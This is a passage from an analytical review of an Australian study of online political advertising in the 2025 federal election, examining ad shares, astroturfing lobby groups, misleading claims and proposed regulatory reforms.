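The political share of the collection is more reliable than the count, because ads missed at random would not change it much. A few days before the vote, Angus, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *What political ads are Australians seeing online?*, put the share at less than 2 per cent. The submission's totals give 2.6 per cent. The Point (2026), a news site that quotes the team's final report, gives 3 per cent. Bruns's notes on a November 2025 talk by Angus list 5 per cent for Facebook, 2 per cent for Instagram and virtually nothing for TikTok.

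These figures are compatible. Most of the political ads arrived in the last days of the campaign, after the team had published its first estimate, and 2.6 rounds to 3. The platform figures would also average 2.6 per cent if, for example, 30 per cent of the ads came from Facebook, 55 per cent from Instagram and 15 per cent from TikTok. TikTok does not carry paid political advertising, as Riboldi and Vromen note in *Third-party campaigning*, so its near-zero share does not measure how much political content its users saw in ordinary videos.

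The team launched its final report, *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*, on 24 March 2026. The word "flood" in the title of ADM+S's press release, *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (2026), is an overstatement. Over four weeks, the average participant received one political ad every five days, and only some of those were hidden or misleading.

In the April article, Angus and his co-authors wrote that most participants were seeing very few political ads, and called social media ads "just the tip of the iceberg". They argued that much online persuasion happens through influencers, recommended videos and posts that nobody has paid to promote. This is probably right, but the study can't confirm it, because MOAT deletes unpaid posts. An average also hides differences between voters. Bruns's notes mention a concentration of political ads in Queensland, in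 electorates such as Brisbane, Griffith and Moreton, though that could partly reflect where the team recruited participants.

### How much came from outside the parties

Angus has paid most attention to third-party campaigners, groups that campaign without being parties or candidates. The team has given conflicting accounts of how many of the ads came from these groups. In April 2025 it reported roughly one third-party ad for every party ad. In September it put third parties at about 7 per cent of the political ads, or some 40 ads across 106 phones. The March 2026 press release claimed that third-party groups "dominated" political advertising.

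A late surge of party ads cannot explain the difference between the April and September figures. If the phones recorded only about 40 third-party ads in the whole campaign, a one-to-one ratio in April would mean they had recorded at most 80 political ads by then. The other 500 would all have had to appear in the last few days, with no third-party ads among them. The April ratio may have drawn on PoliDashboard as well as the phones, or the team may have changed its definition of a third party. The 7 per cent figure is safer because it comes with a total.

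"Dominated" may refer to money. According to Bruns, Angus's analysis of the ad library found that supposedly unaffiliated advocacy groups spent the most on Facebook, ahead of the Coalition and Labor. Yet the submission reports that each major party spent more than $9 million on Meta's platforms in four months, while the largest third party in its list, the conservative lobby group Advance, spent between $1.0 million and $1.6 million. The submission places Advance "in the same league as the major parties", which is fairer for reach than for spending, because Advance had about 30 per cent as many impressions as either major party but spent 11 to 18 per cent as much.

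The submission's list of big spenders contains only groups on the right or in favour of fossil fuels or nuclear power. Riboldi and Vromen used both Meta's and Google's ad libraries and found a different balance. Between 28 March and 3 May, the top spender was the Australian Council of Trade Unions, with $1.41 million, followed by Advance with $1.34 million and Climate 200, which funds independent candidates, with just under $1 million. Thirteen of the top 20 third parties campaigned against the Coalition and spent almost $4.9 million in total. The two that openly favoured the Coalition spent about $1.6 million, and all seven right-wing groups in the top 20, including those two, spent $3.1 million. *The Astroturfing Election Report* (2025), by the climate campaign group Comms Declare, also found that pro-climate groups had outspent their opponents, by $2.4 million to $640,000.

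The unions spent two-thirds of their money on Google and YouTube ads, which MOAT did not cover during the election, so the phones could not have recorded most of their campaign, the largest by a third party. Trumpet of Patriots, a minor party backed by the mining magnate Clive Palmer, spent more on Google than any other party, so the phones would also have missed much of its advertising.

### Groups that pose as grassroots movements

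Angus mainly objects to astroturfing, which means presenting a funded or organised campaign as a spontaneous grassroots one. Spending alone does not make a campaign deceptive.

His best-documented case is Australians for Natural Gas, whose ads showed tradespeople, families and cooks with the slogan "It's time to turn on the gas". Participants' phones recorded some of these ads, which proves that they reached voters. According to the ad library, the group spent between $33,000 and $49,000 on Meta. Neither the phone data nor the ad library could show who was behind the group, but the ABC reported on emails in which Freshwater Strategy, the Coalition's polling firm, was helping to run a campaign to boost support for gas.

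Mums for Nuclear presented itself as a group of parents worried about household bills. It had fewer than 600 followers on social media but bought more than 1.2 million impressions for between $49,000 and $61,500. One ad claimed that nuclear energy had "taken the same as 400 million cars off the road", a figure that Angus and colleagues trace to selective international data. They note that the group's ads featured lobbyists linked to the Coalition's nuclear policy, and describe the group as modelled on Mothers for Nuclear, which campaigns in the United States and Germany. This is weaker evidence than the ABC's emails, because supporters of nuclear power might well appear in such ads without the Coalition organising them, and real parents can copy a foreign campaign.

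A third group, Energy for Australians, chose almost the same name as Energy for Australia, an existing grassroots campaign against nuclear power. Energy for Australians spent between $100,000 and $113,000 and had almost no online presence before April 2025. This evidence comes from the group's public pages and the ad library. The similar names could easily have confused voters, whether or not the group intended it.

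Journalists were also essential in identifying who was behind Australians for Prosperity, which the ABC linked to wealthy donors, former conservative politicians and coal interests. Climate 200 then ran its own ads telling voters who was funding the group.

Angus and colleagues argue that groups such as these avoided registering with the Australian Electoral Commission despite apparently spending enough to require it. Riboldi and Vromen give the threshold for a "significant third party" as $250,000 in a financial year. Australians for Prosperity exceeded that on advertising alone. Mums for Nuclear and Australians for Natural Gas each spent less than a quarter of that amount on Meta, so they would have had to register only if they had spent heavily elsewhere. Riboldi and Vromen found ten third parties over the threshold, four of which had not registered as significant before the election.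 Two of those four, Liberals Against Nuclear and Climate Action Network Australia, campaigned against the Coalition.

According to Klan, who edits The Klaxon, a website hostile to these lobby groups, Angus told the Senate inquiry that right-wing astroturf groups hid their funding, while pro-climate groups such as Parents for Climate "are who they are on the label". This does not contradict the registration finding, since a group can be open about its aims and still fail to register, but incomplete disclosure was a problem on both sides. Klan also counts Advance among the fake grassroots groups, whereas the submission calls it "not strictly an astroturf organisation" and criticises it instead for Facebook pages named "Election News", which imitated journalism.

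### Misleading claims, scams and infant formula

The final report, as The Point quotes it, found that both Labor and the Liberal National Party had made misleading claims about each other's policies, often on the cost of living. It singled out Trumpet of Patriots for claims that China was preparing a ground invasion. Whether an ad's text comes from an ad library or a phone, someone has to judge whether it is misleading. The press release calls misleading ads "widespread", but the submission does not count them or give a test for identifying them, so readers cannot tell how widespread they were.

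The phones are a better source on scam ads than Meta's library, which does not keep these ads for long because scammers don't declare them as political. The final report also raised a concern about AI and deepfake-style content, which the two versions of the press release describe differently. ADM+S wrote of its growing use "in political messaging", while QUT (2026) wrote "in the advertising ecosystem". QUT's wording is safer because both versions mention AI in connection with scams and impersonation, which need not be political, and neither gives an example of a party or lobby group using a deepfake.

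The Observatory's data on commercial ads may prove more useful than its election data. In *Summary of Infant and Toddler Formula Ads*, Parker, Luong and colleagues (2025) found that more than a quarter of participants aged 16 to 44 had received ads for formula during the 2025 collection, a result no ad library could have produced. They do not name the tool they used, but it was almost certainly MOAT, since phase 1 was over by then.

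### From the evidence to new rules

Angus was arguing for new rules before the election study began. In February 2025, Angus and Andrejevic criticised the federal government for withdrawing a truth-in-political-advertising bill, noted that the pre-election advertising ban did not apply online, and cited the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model for access to platform data. The September submission added calls for funding disclosure, honest labels for lobby groups and money for independent monitoring. Some of these ideas did not come from the election data, so each needs checking against what the study found.

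Truth in advertising is the most prominent issue. Australian consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers, but no federal law forbids misleading claims in political ads. Angus and colleagues point out that a gas company that exaggerates the benefits of gas may face action from the consumer regulator, but may escape it by paying a community-style group to make the same claim as political advertising.

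Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, the think tank that publishes The Point, says South Australia has had a truth in political advertising law for forty years and calls it "popular, practical and constitutional". He is replying to politicians' long-standing objection that political truth is too hard to regulate. The law makes it an offence to authorise or publish an electoral ad that is materially inaccurate and misleading, and the state's electoral commissioner can ask for a withdrawal and a retraction. The Australian Capital Territory has similar rules. South Australia's example shows that such a law can work, but not that one would cope with thousands of versions of an ad in a national campaign. The submission itself calls the existing enforcement "meek" by that standard.

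A truth law would also fail to address much of what the team objects to. A regulator could test the claim about a Chinese invasion, but could do little about the slogan "Can't afford power. Can't afford Labor", which Angus and colleagues criticise for leaving out global energy markets. The law would not affect a front group whose ads were accurate, either.

Real-time disclosure of donors is aimed at those groups. Australian ads must carry the name and address of whoever authorised them, but this can be an unknown person at an office in Sydney, and the public learns who donated only long after the vote. The astroturfing cases are good evidence for the proposal, since journalists had to uncover who was involved. But a list of donors might not have exposed the link between Australians for Natural Gas and the Coalition's pollster, which was helping to run the group's campaign and may not have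 given it any money. Angus also told the inquiry that the present rules make it easy to "wash" money through several front organisations and trusts. In that case, faster disclosure would reveal only the last organisation the money passed through, unless the law also required groups to identify the original source. According to Bruns, third parties might be growing in response to tighter limits on donations to political parties.

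Broadcasters may not run political ads in the last three days before an election, but platforms may. Most of the political ads recorded by the phones arrived near the end of the campaign, which offers some support for closing this gap. However, campaigns advertise most heavily near polling day anyway, so the timing does not show that parties had moved money online because of the ban. The number of participants may also have grown, as the submission describes people installing the app during the final fortnight. Angus and Andrejevic had made a better argument in February, that nobody has time to challenge a false ad that appears the day before the vote. "Consistent" rules could equally mean lifting the ban on television and radio, although Angus plainly does not want that.

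The evidence directly supports requiring accurate labels. Groups on Meta's platforms choose their own category, and Angus and colleagues found political lobbyists listed under "environmental conservation" and "non-profit". But it is hard to decide which groups are genuine. Angus told the inquiry that astroturf groups can attract real supporters who don't know who is behind them, and a group with a corporate founder and thousands of sincere members is neither clearly genuine nor clearly astroturf. A platform could display a group's main funders instead of a category, but it would need the disclosure law to find out who they were.

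In October 2025 Angus asked the inquiry for a law that would give researchers access to platform data, modelled on the Digital Services Act but going further. The small size of the election study is a good argument for this, because forty third-party ads are too few to work out whom the advertisers were targeting, and Meta has the full delivery records. Donated data would still be useful as an independent check on the data platforms provided.

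Angus and colleagues also want long-term public funding for monitoring, with the platforms paying part of the cost. They argue that without the Observatory's tools these ads would have gone largely unseen. This is true of the scam and formula ads, but less so of the astroturfing cases, where most of the detail came from Meta's ad library and from reporters. The team has an interest in this funding too, because it proposes the Australian Internet Observatory, its partner in building MOAT, as a recipient.

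### What Parliament and the government have done

The Senate committee reported in March 2026, the same week as the election study. The Greens' *Committee report tackles the integrity gap on climate change and energy debate* (2026) reports 21 recommendations in a majority report that Labor, the Liberals and the Greens all supported. The Senate Select Committee on Information Integrity's *The Integrity Gap* (2026) recommends that the government adopt the United Nations principles on information integrity and make sure the corporate and consumer regulators have enough resources.

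The team got part of what it wanted on funding. ADM+S's *Australian Internet Observatory central to information integrity on climate change* (2026) reports that the committee recommended that the government "explore funding models" for independent monitoring, and named the Australian Internet Observatory as an example. This recommendation would not commit the government to paying for the monitoring. The committee also recommended more money for social science research on threats to climate and energy information.

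There has been less movement on truth in advertising. The government never introduced its earlier bill to Parliament. In April 2026 Browne could still say that it was "perfectly legal to lie in a political ad in Australia", and in September his institute was still pressing the case in The Point's *Australians want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?*
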